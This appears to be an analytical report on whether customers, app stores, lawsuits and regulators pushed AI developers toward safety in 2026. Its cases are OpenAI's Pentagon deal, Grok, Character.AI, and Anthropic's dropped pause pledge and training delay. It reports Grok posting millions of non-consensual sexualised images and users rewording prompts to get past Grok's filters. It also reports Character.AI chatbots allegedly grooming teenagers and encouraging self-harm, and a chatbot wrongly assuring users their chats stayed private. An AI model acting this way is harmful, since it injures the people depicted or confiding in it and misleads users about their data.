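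Users could read only the clauses OpenAI chose to publish, and they couldn't check whether the Pentagon followed them, because it would use the models on classified networks. OpenAI says it can verify compliance using its own filters and staff with security clearances. For everyone else, the promise that the models won't be used to spy on Americans is a credence quality, like the dolphin-friendly label on tuna.

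The case is still encouraging in that some customers acted even though surveillance and autonomous weapons mostly endanger people who aren't choosing between AI subscriptions. Customers have the least self-interest in acting when the harm falls on outsiders. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the surge to Claude as a sign that Anthropic's mission and commercial interests may be better aligned than critics had assumed. Anthropic gave up a contract worth up to $200 million and gained many users, which other developers have probably noticed. OpenAI offered new terms within three days.

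MediaPost's commentary is more sceptical, arguing that consumer boycotts seldom work even when people understand what they are buying and have alternatives, and that most AI consumers meet neither condition. The claim that they lack alternatives seems too strong, since ChatGPT users could download Claude or Gemini, even if moving years of chat history was difficult. The claim that they don't understand what they are buying is harder to dismiss. Users understood the Pentagon contract, or thought they did, but a model is far more difficult to understand.

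The reputation condition helps explain why OpenAI changed the wording but kept the deal. The chance of exposure, p, was 1, because OpenAI announced the agreement itself. The share of future profit at risk, q, was apparently small. Even in Alberto's scenario of ten million departures, lost subscriptions would take 20 months to add up to $200 million, the maximum value of Anthropic's contract. If OpenAI had dropped the agreement, it would also have lost its standing with the government. It gave up almost nothing by adding two clauses, so a modest threat from customers and staff was enough to secure them.

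For most safety decisions, p is far below 1. A developer that cuts a month of testing doesn't announce it, and no rival publicly refuses to do the same. The users who deleted ChatGPT in March were reacting to the contrast between a Friday night announcement and a rival's public refusal a few hours earlier.

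## Grok's sexualised images and its user numbers in early 2026

Two months before the boycott of ChatGPT, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce millions of sexualised images, many of them showing real women without their consent. Grok posted the images publicly on X, the social network that xAI also owns, so anyone could see the safety failure. But the images mainly harmed the people in them, while the customers who requested them got what they wanted.

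### What Grok posted

Grok has its own account on X, where anyone could ask it to alter a photograph and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From then until 8 January, Grok posted over 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

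The New York Times reporters used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether each image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, which implies about three million. The Center's figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children. It counted images of anyone in swimwear or underwear, so some were probably mild. Neither estimate separates people who had consented, as Musk had, from those who hadn't.

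The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives a total of 4.6 million images for the Center's period. Scaling the sample up to that total gives about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Because the sample had only 101 such images, sampling error alone means the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. By comparison, one of the largest forums for faked sexual videos of real people held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

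### Harm to people who aren't customers

This is an almost pure externality, and customers may not correct it. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant has 1,000 subscribers paying $10 a month, and it starts editing photos to undress people on request. Twenty subscribers cancel in disgust and 30 join for the feature, so revenue rises by $100 a month. If each new subscriber makes one picture a month, and each victim would have paid $200 to prevent it, the victims lose $6,000 a month, none of which appears in the developer's accounts.

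Every subscriber already knows what the assistant does, so p in the reputation condition is 1. The developer still gains unless enough customers leave or someone else imposes a cost. The condition so far has left out fines, lawsuits and removal from app stores. If L stands for their expected cost, the harmful feature doesn't pay when

s + g < q × V + L.

In the example, the feature costs nothing to offer and brings in $100 a month more than the company loses from departing customers. L must therefore exceed $100 a month to make the feature unprofitable.

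The victims who used X couldn't protect themselves by leaving it, either. A woman who closed her account would no longer have seen the pictures of herself, but anyone with a copy of her photograph could still have made them. Some victims complained, including one woman who wrote "Immediately delete this" under an image of herself on 5 January.

Other customers might still have left on the victims' behalf, as some ChatGPT users did over the Pentagon agreement.

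### What happened to Grok's user numbers

Grok's growth is weak evidence that customers rewarded it. Nolan reports Apptopia's estimate that Grok's share of the chatbot app market rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% in January 2026. But Grok only became a separate app in January 2025, according to Appfigures' *Elon's ChatGPT Competitor Finally Got Its Own App*, so the comparison starts from almost nothing, and most of the growth came before the scandal over sexualised images.

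Monthly estimates show the trend better. The table uses Similarweb's figures, taken from Aigazine for late 2025 and January and from Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) for the spring. The other download figures are from AppMagic, another tracking company, as reported by Social Media Today.

| Millions, Grok's app | Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2026 | Mar 2026 | Apr 2026 |
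|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users (Similarweb) | 41 | 47 | 60 | not given | not given |
| Downloads (Similarweb) | 10 | 11 | 16 | not given | not given |
| Downloads (AppMagic) | not given | not given | over 20 | not given | 8.3 |
| Average daily users (Similarweb) | not given | not given | not given | 13.9 | 12.2 |

Grok's monthly users grew by about 14% in December. Another month at that rate would have brought them to roughly 53.5 million in January, so about half of January's rise of 13 million continued the existing trend. The scandal probably added at most the other 6.5 million. Without them, Grok's 15.2% market share would have been a little under 14%. This calculation is crude because it applies worldwide monthly figures to an American market share, but it suggests that the scandal accounts for no more than about a tenth of the year's gain.

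The scandal may not have caused even that much. People like image tools for harmless reasons, and Google's Gemini had recently grown with the help of Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that became popular without a similar scandal. Millions of people also learned from news coverage that Grok could edit photographs. Some may have installed the app because X had restricted Grok's public account but not the app. The published totals don't separate these people from those who came to undress someone in a photo.

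If many users left Grok over the sexualised images, newcomers more than replaced them. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* estimates that worldwide daily use of Grok was 56% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. American churn, the share of users who stop using the app, was 36%, down from 45% in the second quarter of 2025. A short burst of departures in January might not show up in a quarterly average, and churn often falls as a new app loses users who were only curious. Still, these figures show nothing like the jump in ChatGPT deletions the day after OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement.

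Grok's average daily users fell by 12% between March and April, and the app dropped from second place worldwide in January to fifth, behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Downloads in April were nearly 60% below January's peak. These declines came about three months after the worst of the scandal, which is late for a protest. Social Media Today connects the fall in downloads with the decision to reserve some of Grok's functions for paying users. If that is right, Grok lost some users because xAI had restricted the product. However, those users may have objected only to the price of image editing, which was no longer free, and Claude was growing quickly at the same time.

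X, where the images appeared, shows no clear drop in users either. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in its history, but he did not mention the images. Monthly users rose from 520 million in December to 550 million in March, according to company figures reported by Social Media Today. Apptopia estimates that a fifth of X's American users stopped using it in the first quarter, but this rate had risen every quarter since early 2024, when it was 14%.

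Subscriptions also grew. Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports 1.9 million paying Grok subscribers and 4.4 million for X at the end of March. Revenue from the two rose by $177 million in the first quarter, nearly half as much as in the whole of 2025. Restricting image editing to paying customers may have helped, but it isn't possible to tell from the total what people were paying for.

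### Do users want looser rules?

There is little direct evidence that people choose Grok for its looser rules. The best comes from Awan and colleagues' survey, in which the 26 Grok users were the only group to rank content policy first among their reasons. The images show considerable demand for something other assistants refuse to do, but not how many people wanted it, because 1,000 people making 1,800 images each would produce the same total as 1.8 million people making one each.

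Grok's customers and victims were largely different groups. Apptopia found that 82% of Grok's American weekly users in February were men, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. According to Computer Weekly, AI Forensics examined images in 50,000 posts mentioning Grok around the new year. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

However, people who want an assistant with fewer rules do not necessarily want to undress strangers. A developer could let adults create nude fictional characters and still refuse to alter photographs of real people. Such a developer would probably keep most of the customers who dislike refusals, including novelists who want to write explicit scenes.

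Musk seems to have wanted to keep these customers. In March, according to PC Gamer, he said that Grok's image generator would allow anything permitted in an R-rated film, which under-17s in America may see only with an adult. His rocket company, SpaceX, had bought xAI in February. While preparing to sell shares to the public, SpaceX told investors that features such as Grok's "Spicy" mode could cause "user or advertiser backlash", lawsuits and action by regulators, but it evidently considered the mode worth the risk.

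### What changed the product

xAI restricted Grok within two weeks, while the app was still gaining users. The order of events suggests that governments and app stores mattered more than departing customers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacts X and demands an explanation by 9 January |
| 8 January | X limits image creation by Grok's account to paying users |
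| 9 January | Three American senators ask Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X bars everyone from using Grok's account to show real people in revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 3 February | Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opens its own |

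The restriction of 8 January considerably reduced the number of images, but it also made a harmful feature a reason to subscribe. Senator Ron Wyden, quoted by The Record, said users now had to "pay for the privilege of producing horrific images". Earlier that week, Musk had reacted to news of the images with a laughing emoji.

Apple privately put pressure on the developers of X and Grok. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes a letter from Apple to the senators, obtained by NBC News. Apple had found that both apps broke its rules and demanded a plan to fix the violations. It rejected xAI's first attempt as insufficient. According to a passage quoted by MacTech (2026), Apple then decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not, and warned that it could remove Grok. Apple approved Grok after more changes.

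MacRumors credits Apple with instigating the changes. Apple had a reason to appear firm, since it was answering senators who had accused it of failing to enforce its own rules, and regulators were also making demands at the time. But its threat to remove Grok was serious. Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* estimates that people downloaded Grok seven million times from Apple's store in January, which is between a third and a half of all its downloads that month, depending on whose total is used. Removal would have cut off new iPhone users whether or not they cared about the images, while a customer boycott of that size would have needed millions of people to act together.

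Apple also had a commercial reason to protect the victims, even though it had no direct stake in their welfare. It defends its control over iPhone apps by arguing that its reviews keep users safe, and the senators pointed out that tolerating Grok would weaken that argument in court.

The restrictions are further evidence that legal pressure mattered. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that xAI says it stops users from making sexualised images of real people in places where this is illegal. A company trying to win back disgusted customers would have had little reason to limit the ban to those places. X's January restrictions covered Grok's public account but not its app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Public images had caused most of the outcry, but they were also the ones Ofcom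 could act on. In February, Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, because the law mostly covers content that users share with one another or find through search.

xAI's side described the problem as misuse. A statement quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts may sometimes have unexpected results, and that the company fixes such bugs immediately. Hacking is a poor explanation for January, when ordinary users made plain requests in public and Grok fulfilled them by the hundred thousand. It fits later cases better. In April, X said that it prohibited undressing real people and used prompt filters, continuous monitoring and frequent model updates to prevent it. NBC News found far fewer such images on X by then, but some users had reworded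 their requests and got past the safeguards. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images after users said that the people shown had not consented.

Advertisers may have added to the pressure. X's advertising sales fell by $100 million in the first quarter, which SpaceX blamed on a temporary problem with new tools for advertisers. Some advertisers could have left because of the images, but no published figures separate the two causes.

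The legal costs could exceed any losses from customers' reactions. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) mentions more than $500 million set aside for possible losses in court, though this may also cover unrelated lawsuits. Grok's 1.9 million subscribers would take over two years to pay that much at $10 a month, the price of its cheapest American plan. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also warned investors about a large Irish privacy inquiry and the possibility that app stores would remove the company's apps.

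Regulators are slower than Apple, though. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases it can ask a court to block the service in Britain. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, nine months after it began. Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not decided whether X broke the law.

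## Character.AI and the safety of teenagers

The teenagers in the lawsuits against Character.AI were its own users, whereas Grok's images mostly harmed people who were not its customers. The teenagers' parents also had strong reason to take the app away. Market discipline should therefore work better here, provided the teenager or parent can tell that something is wrong.

Character.AI lets people create chatbots with distinct personalities and talk to ones that others have made. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company in 2026, describes characters modelled on celebrities and fictional figures, and quotes a marketing promise that they are "good at pretending to be real". Anyone can chat for free. The company earns money from subscriptions and, since mid-2025, adverts.

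Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of two hours a day on it, according to a sworn declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams, reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The true share of minors may be higher than a tenth, because children can give a false date of birth.

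### What teenagers and parents can see

A teenager who uses Character.AI can easily judge whether a character is entertaining, but it is much harder to tell whether months of conversation are making them lonelier or more anxious. A 14-year-old's mood has many possible causes, and nobody can observe how the same teenager would have felt without the app. Teenagers who are drifting away from their friends because of the app may value it most, since its characters always have time to talk.

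Some characters present themselves as professionals. The Illinois statement mentions a "therapist" and a "physician", and says that users discuss self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. A teenager who confides in the "therapist" relies on it both to diagnose the problem and to help, as a car owner relies on a mechanic.

A parent can see a child typing on a phone but not what the conversation says. A child who uses the app for the average of two hours a day has 14 hours of conversation a week, and a parent who read ten minutes of it would see about 1%. From March 2025, parents could get a weekly email showing how long their teenager had spent on the app and which characters the teenager talked to most, if the teenager signed them up. The email left out the conversations, so parents couldn't tell from it whether a character was discussing homework or self-harm.

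Parents therefore have the authority and motive to choose something safer but very little information, while teenagers have more information but less reason to act on it. Because the app is free, many parents don't have a subscription to cancel. Publicity also helps them less than it helped ChatGPT's users in the Pentagon dispute. A parent who reads about a lawsuit still has to find out whether their own child uses Character.AI and, after blocking it, what the child uses next. The child could switch to rivals such as Replika and Chai, which Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* compares with Character.AI.

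The company knew much more than either of them. According to the Illinois statement, it flagged some users and gave them risk scores. When it put itself up for sale in 2026, 42 attorneys general complained that it had disclosed its safety failures and possible legal trouble to bidders but not to users, the states or the court. If they are right, a bidder could learn more about the company's safety than the parent of a child who used its product every day.

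### From the first lawsuit to bankruptcy

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate that the chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed him, and that the company had designed them to gain children's trust and replace real relationships.

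Two Texas families sued Character.AI and its backer Google in December 2024. According to Futurism, they alleged that chatbot characters had encouraged their children to harm themselves and to be violent. Within days, the Texas Attorney General opened investigations into Character.AI and several other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord, under state privacy laws. One of these laws requires companies to give parents tools to manage the privacy settings on their child's account.

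The largest change to the product came after a year of such lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that the company promised to identify users under 18 and, by 25 November 2025, stop them from having open-ended conversations with its characters. According to Adams's declaration, this took several months, so the company may have missed its deadline. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, and no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths and injuries. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the case the first of its kind by a state.

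The table sets these events beside the nearest available figures for use and revenue.

| Date | Event | Nearest figures |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies | Subscriptions: $0.6 million a month (January) |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | 28 million monthly users (mid-2024) |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue, and Texas investigates | 139,000 paying subscribers; 20 million monthly users (early 2025) |
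| September 2025 | Garcia testifies to the Senate | More than two hours a day per user; adverts: $0.5 million a month (July) |
| October–November 2025 | The company announces and begins its limits on under-18s | not available |
| January 2026 | The company settles with families, and Kentucky sues | "Over 20 million" monthly users, according to Kentucky |
| October 2026 | The company files for bankruptcy | 12 million monthly users; two hours a day; subscriptions $2.8 million and adverts $2.5 million a month (August) |

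The revenue figures and the last user count come from the sworn declaration, so they are probably the most reliable. The user counts for 2024 and early 2025 come from RoboRhythms, a website that cites no source for them.

### Did users leave?

If RoboRhythms is right, Character.AI lost 8 million monthly users, or 29%, over a period that included the first lawsuits. Some of those who left may have been teenagers whose parents had read about Sewell's death. But the fall may be partly seasonal, because the earlier user count is from the middle of the year, when many young people are on holiday, and the later one is from the school term. RoboRhythms thinks the users who left had tried the product and decided it wasn't worth coming back to. Monthly figures would show whether the fall began before or after October 2024, but none seem to be public.

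Character.AI's subscription revenue grew during two years of reports about dead and injured teenagers, so paying customers don't appear to have left. At about $10 a month each, the 139,000 subscribers of December 2024 would have brought in up to $1.4 million that month, more than twice what subscriptions had earned in January. By August 2026, subscription revenue had doubled again, which the company credits to marketing "and other efforts". A temporary drop in 2025 could have gone unrecorded, and most subscribers may have been adults who had no child to worry about.

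Use fell further after the company restricted the product. Monthly users dropped 40%, from about 20 million to 12 million. The drop is hard to date because the figure Kentucky gave in January 2026 could easily have been a year old.

If the registered ages are roughly right, the limits on under-18s can explain only part of this drop. With a tenth of accounts belonging to minors, losing all of them would have cut the total from 20 million to 18 million, leaving another 6 million to explain. Minors may have been more active than other users, though, and the new age checks would also have caught some who had registered as adults. Other users may have left because they didn't want to prove their age.

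The company also made the product worse in ways that had little to do with safety. 404 Media reported that it had removed several models that users liked, and that one user found the replacement "lobotomized". It had also added many adverts, as well as new content filters and age verification. Someone who stopped using Character.AI in 2026 could have been objecting to any of these changes. Users averaged about two hours a day both before and after, so the people who stayed seem to have used it as heavily as ever.

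Some of the complaints were about the safety measures themselves. A petition called *Revert character ai's age verification policy* asks the company to make age checks optional, because many people rely on the app for "mental support and creative expression". An adult could reasonably object to handing over identity documents, but an optional check wouldn't keep many children out, because they could decline it. As with the campaign for GPT-4o, the users who complained loudest wanted fewer restrictions, while most of the parents who wanted more restrictions didn't use the product.

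Parents got the product changed by suing. In the reputation condition, the cost that mattered was therefore L, the expected cost of lawsuits and regulation, rather than q × V, the profit lost when customers leave. The company called its limits on teenagers "extraordinary steps" that it believed were right, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It may have been sincere, but it took those steps a year after the first lawsuit, and more lawsuits had been filed in the meantime.

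### Why the company went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and the sale of its assets was in the news through November. The company said that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it without enough cash (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Its explanation doesn't mention customers leaving over safety, so the bankruptcy doesn't by itself show that the market punished an unsafe product.

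In 2024, Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing, about ten times what its subscriptions could have earned that December, so it was already losing a great deal of money before Garcia sued. It later moved to cheaper chips and began adapting other developers' models instead of building its own. Computing still cost an average of $7 million a month from January to August 2026, and staff cost another $2.5 million. Revenue reached $5.3 million in its best month, so the company would have been losing more than $4 million a month even without legal fees or compensation payments.

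In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) also concludes from the filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

Lawsuits may have done more damage by frightening investors. Koebler points out that other AI companies also lose money, but they survive by raising more or, like Google and Meta, by paying for AI with advertising revenue. Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, but according to Rijo's summary of the declaration, lawsuits and regulators then drove investors away. Because the company was unprofitable and needed their money, legal pressure probably hastened its end, though nobody can say by how much.

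These accounts also show a weakness in the threat of losing customers. In August 2026, the average monthly user brought in about 44 cents and cost about 58 cents in computing alone. A free user who left in protest would usually have saved the company money. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, Character.AI had little to lose except the future profit its investors hoped for. Departing users could hurt the company by lowering those hopes, but a company learns only slowly and indirectly from a falling user count that its product is dangerous.

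### The sale of users' conversations

A user's conversations stay on Character.AI's computers after the user leaves, and they are now part of what the company is selling. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of more than $32 million. Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

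The buyer is also hard for users to judge. Its backers registered it in Delaware on 13 November, a day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and the contract named no parent company or investors. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, identifies the owner as a venture fund run by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Users had some reason to expect that nobody would sell their conversations. Character.AI wrote in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that when users asked a chatbot whether their conversations were private, it said it wouldn't share them "without your explicit permission". The chatbot had no control over whether they were shared. The Justice Department's bankruptcy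 office called the written policy "ambiguous" and thought it might allow the sale of at least some users' chats.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal, under the contract signed in November, depended on a court order moving the chats without asking users for consent again. The company's promises about the chats' privacy would end once the sale closed. The attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could resell it. The company replied that it was not selling to a data buyer, and that it was moving the conversations so that people could keep using their accounts. It also said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. That meets the most serious objection, but it may not protect a teenager who registered with a false age, or a 19-year-old who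 confided in a "therapist" at 16.

The court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), so the terms may still improve. Under the terms the attorneys general described, users who want to leave and keep their private data out of the sale should request deletion before it closes, which the company expects around 31 December.

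Many of the people affected won't know that. Rijo's *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026) reports that the company planned to notify current and past users through its blog and links on the platform, because even emailing all of them would cost too much. The app has 12 million monthly users, so past or inactive users outnumber current ones by more than 12 to 1. People who stopped using the app, perhaps because they didn't trust it, are the least likely to open it and see the notice.

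### Are attached users a special case?

The behavior of Character.AI's users may be a poor guide to how people choose ordinary AI assistants. They talk to characters for two hours a day and some depend on them emotionally, which may be why they stay. Someone who uses Gemini to plan meals has no such bond and can leave more easily after a safety scandal.

This is partly true, but people also become attached to general-purpose assistants, as the campaign for GPT-4o showed. Character.AI isn't a small niche either. Its 163 million current and past users include people who tried it once and people who talk to a character every night, and most of them no longer use it in a given month. Any attachment those people formed was evidently too weak to keep them there, so attachment can't be the only reason safety scandals had so little visible effect.

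Attachment also explains only why users stay once they know about a danger, not why parents find out so late. Parents have the same problem with a general-purpose assistant. A teenager can use one ChatGPT account for help with an essay and, later that evening, for advice about self-harm, while the parent who pays for the subscription knows only about the essay.

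## Anthropic's attempt to compete on safety

Parents got Character.AI to change by suing it. Anthropic's founders hoped for an easier route, in which a careful developer does well in the market and its rivals copy it to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company aims to "make safety something on which AI companies compete" by showing that a developer can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Anthropic's chief executive calls this a race to the top.

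In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) relies less on customers than the slogan suggests. His main example is hiring. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says only that there is "sometimes" a similar effect with customers or the media.

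Researchers can reward safety much better than subscribers can, because they understand the work, can question future colleagues before accepting a job, and are hard to replace. But the evidence that they do so is Amodei's recollection, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice to show Anthropic that they would fit in, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

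Amodei also admits that a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, in which case spreading them is a weak justification for a faster race.

### When to believe a costly signal

Customers can learn more from a costly signal, an act that a low-quality seller would find too expensive to copy, than from an announcement. A high cost isn't enough, because a careless company may be rich too. The act has to cost a careless developer more than it costs a careful one. If B is the extra profit from being thought careful, buyers can believe the signal when

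cost to a careful developer < B < cost to a careless developer.

Suppose a reputation for care is worth $300 million. Letting in outside inspectors costs a careful developer $50 million in staff time, but costs a careless one $500 million because the inspectors publish what they find. Only the careful developer gains by letting them in. Now suppose that delaying a new model costs either developer $200 million. Both would pay that for a $300 million reputation, so the delay tells buyers little, although it costs the careful developer four times as much as the inspectors would. (The careful developer also gets a safer model, which it wants anyway, so it is still somewhat more likely to delay.)

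Customers also have to know about the inspectors. If only one in 100 does, B falls to about $3 million, and increased sales would not be enough reason for either developer to let the inspectors in.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was expensive and widely publicized, and Claude's downloads doubled within two days. The company's other safety decisions in 2026 were much harder for ordinary subscribers to see.

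### The pledge Anthropic dropped in February

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to having stricter safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

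Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic (2026) describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". In return, the company promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to have outside experts review it.

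Anthropic gave several reasons. It had struggled to tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition". That explanation is hard to reconcile with the race to the top, in which competition is supposed to raise standards.

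Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some decided that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic replies that the policy was always meant to be a "living document". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled that employees had said the policy might change as they learned more, but had never said it depended on rivals adopting one too. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. So Anthropic had kept the right to revise its policy, but readers had good reason to think it would pause if the policy required it.

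The pledge was weak as a costly signal from the start. A careless developer could have made the same promise in 2023 without giving anything up, because the promise would require a sacrifice only when a model crossed a threshold, and the company could rewrite the policy before then.

There is no sign that users reacted when Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its dispute with the Pentagon peaked the same week, and Digiday's *In graphic detail* concluded that the public was responding to "the fight it can see — not the fine print it can't". Some subscribers may have left over the policy, but a small number of departures wouldn't show amid such a surge of new users. Anthropic had announced the change on its own website, so p, the chance of exposure in the reputation condition, was 1. The developer's expected loss was still close to zero, probably because very few customers ever heard of the policy.

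### The training delay and the release pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

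Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each such model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that over 100 staff are moving to safety work.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so much of the progress that leads to better models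 continues too.

Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would matter more, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over that research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) judges the 14 days almost indescribably inadequate.

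Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. A company can lose a lot of sales by releasing its best product six weeks late, even if the frontier of AI hardly moves. Better protection against theft is also worth having, no matter how many days the delay adds to the forecast. But if a developer can delay training without falling far behind, a careless rival could also delay training for publicity.

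The rival could also fake a pause. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another answered that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. A third argued that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. These arguments for believing Amodei are reasonable, but they depend on knowing how AI companies work, and a subscriber who uses Claude to write emails will notice only that the next model is late.

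Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, on the morning it announced the delay, according to Reuters figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought, and the price may have moved for other reasons. If the announcement did cause the rise, that supports Amodei's view that caution can be good for business. It also makes the delay a weaker sign that Anthropic is careful, because a careless company would be happy to announce something that raises its share price.

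Karpf (2026), a critic of technology companies' manifestos, argued in September in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and pointed out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale of shares. This argument seems too sweeping, since Anthropic has sometimes benefited from being careful, but it is a fair warning about decisions where caution would cost the company a lot.

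### What specialists could verify

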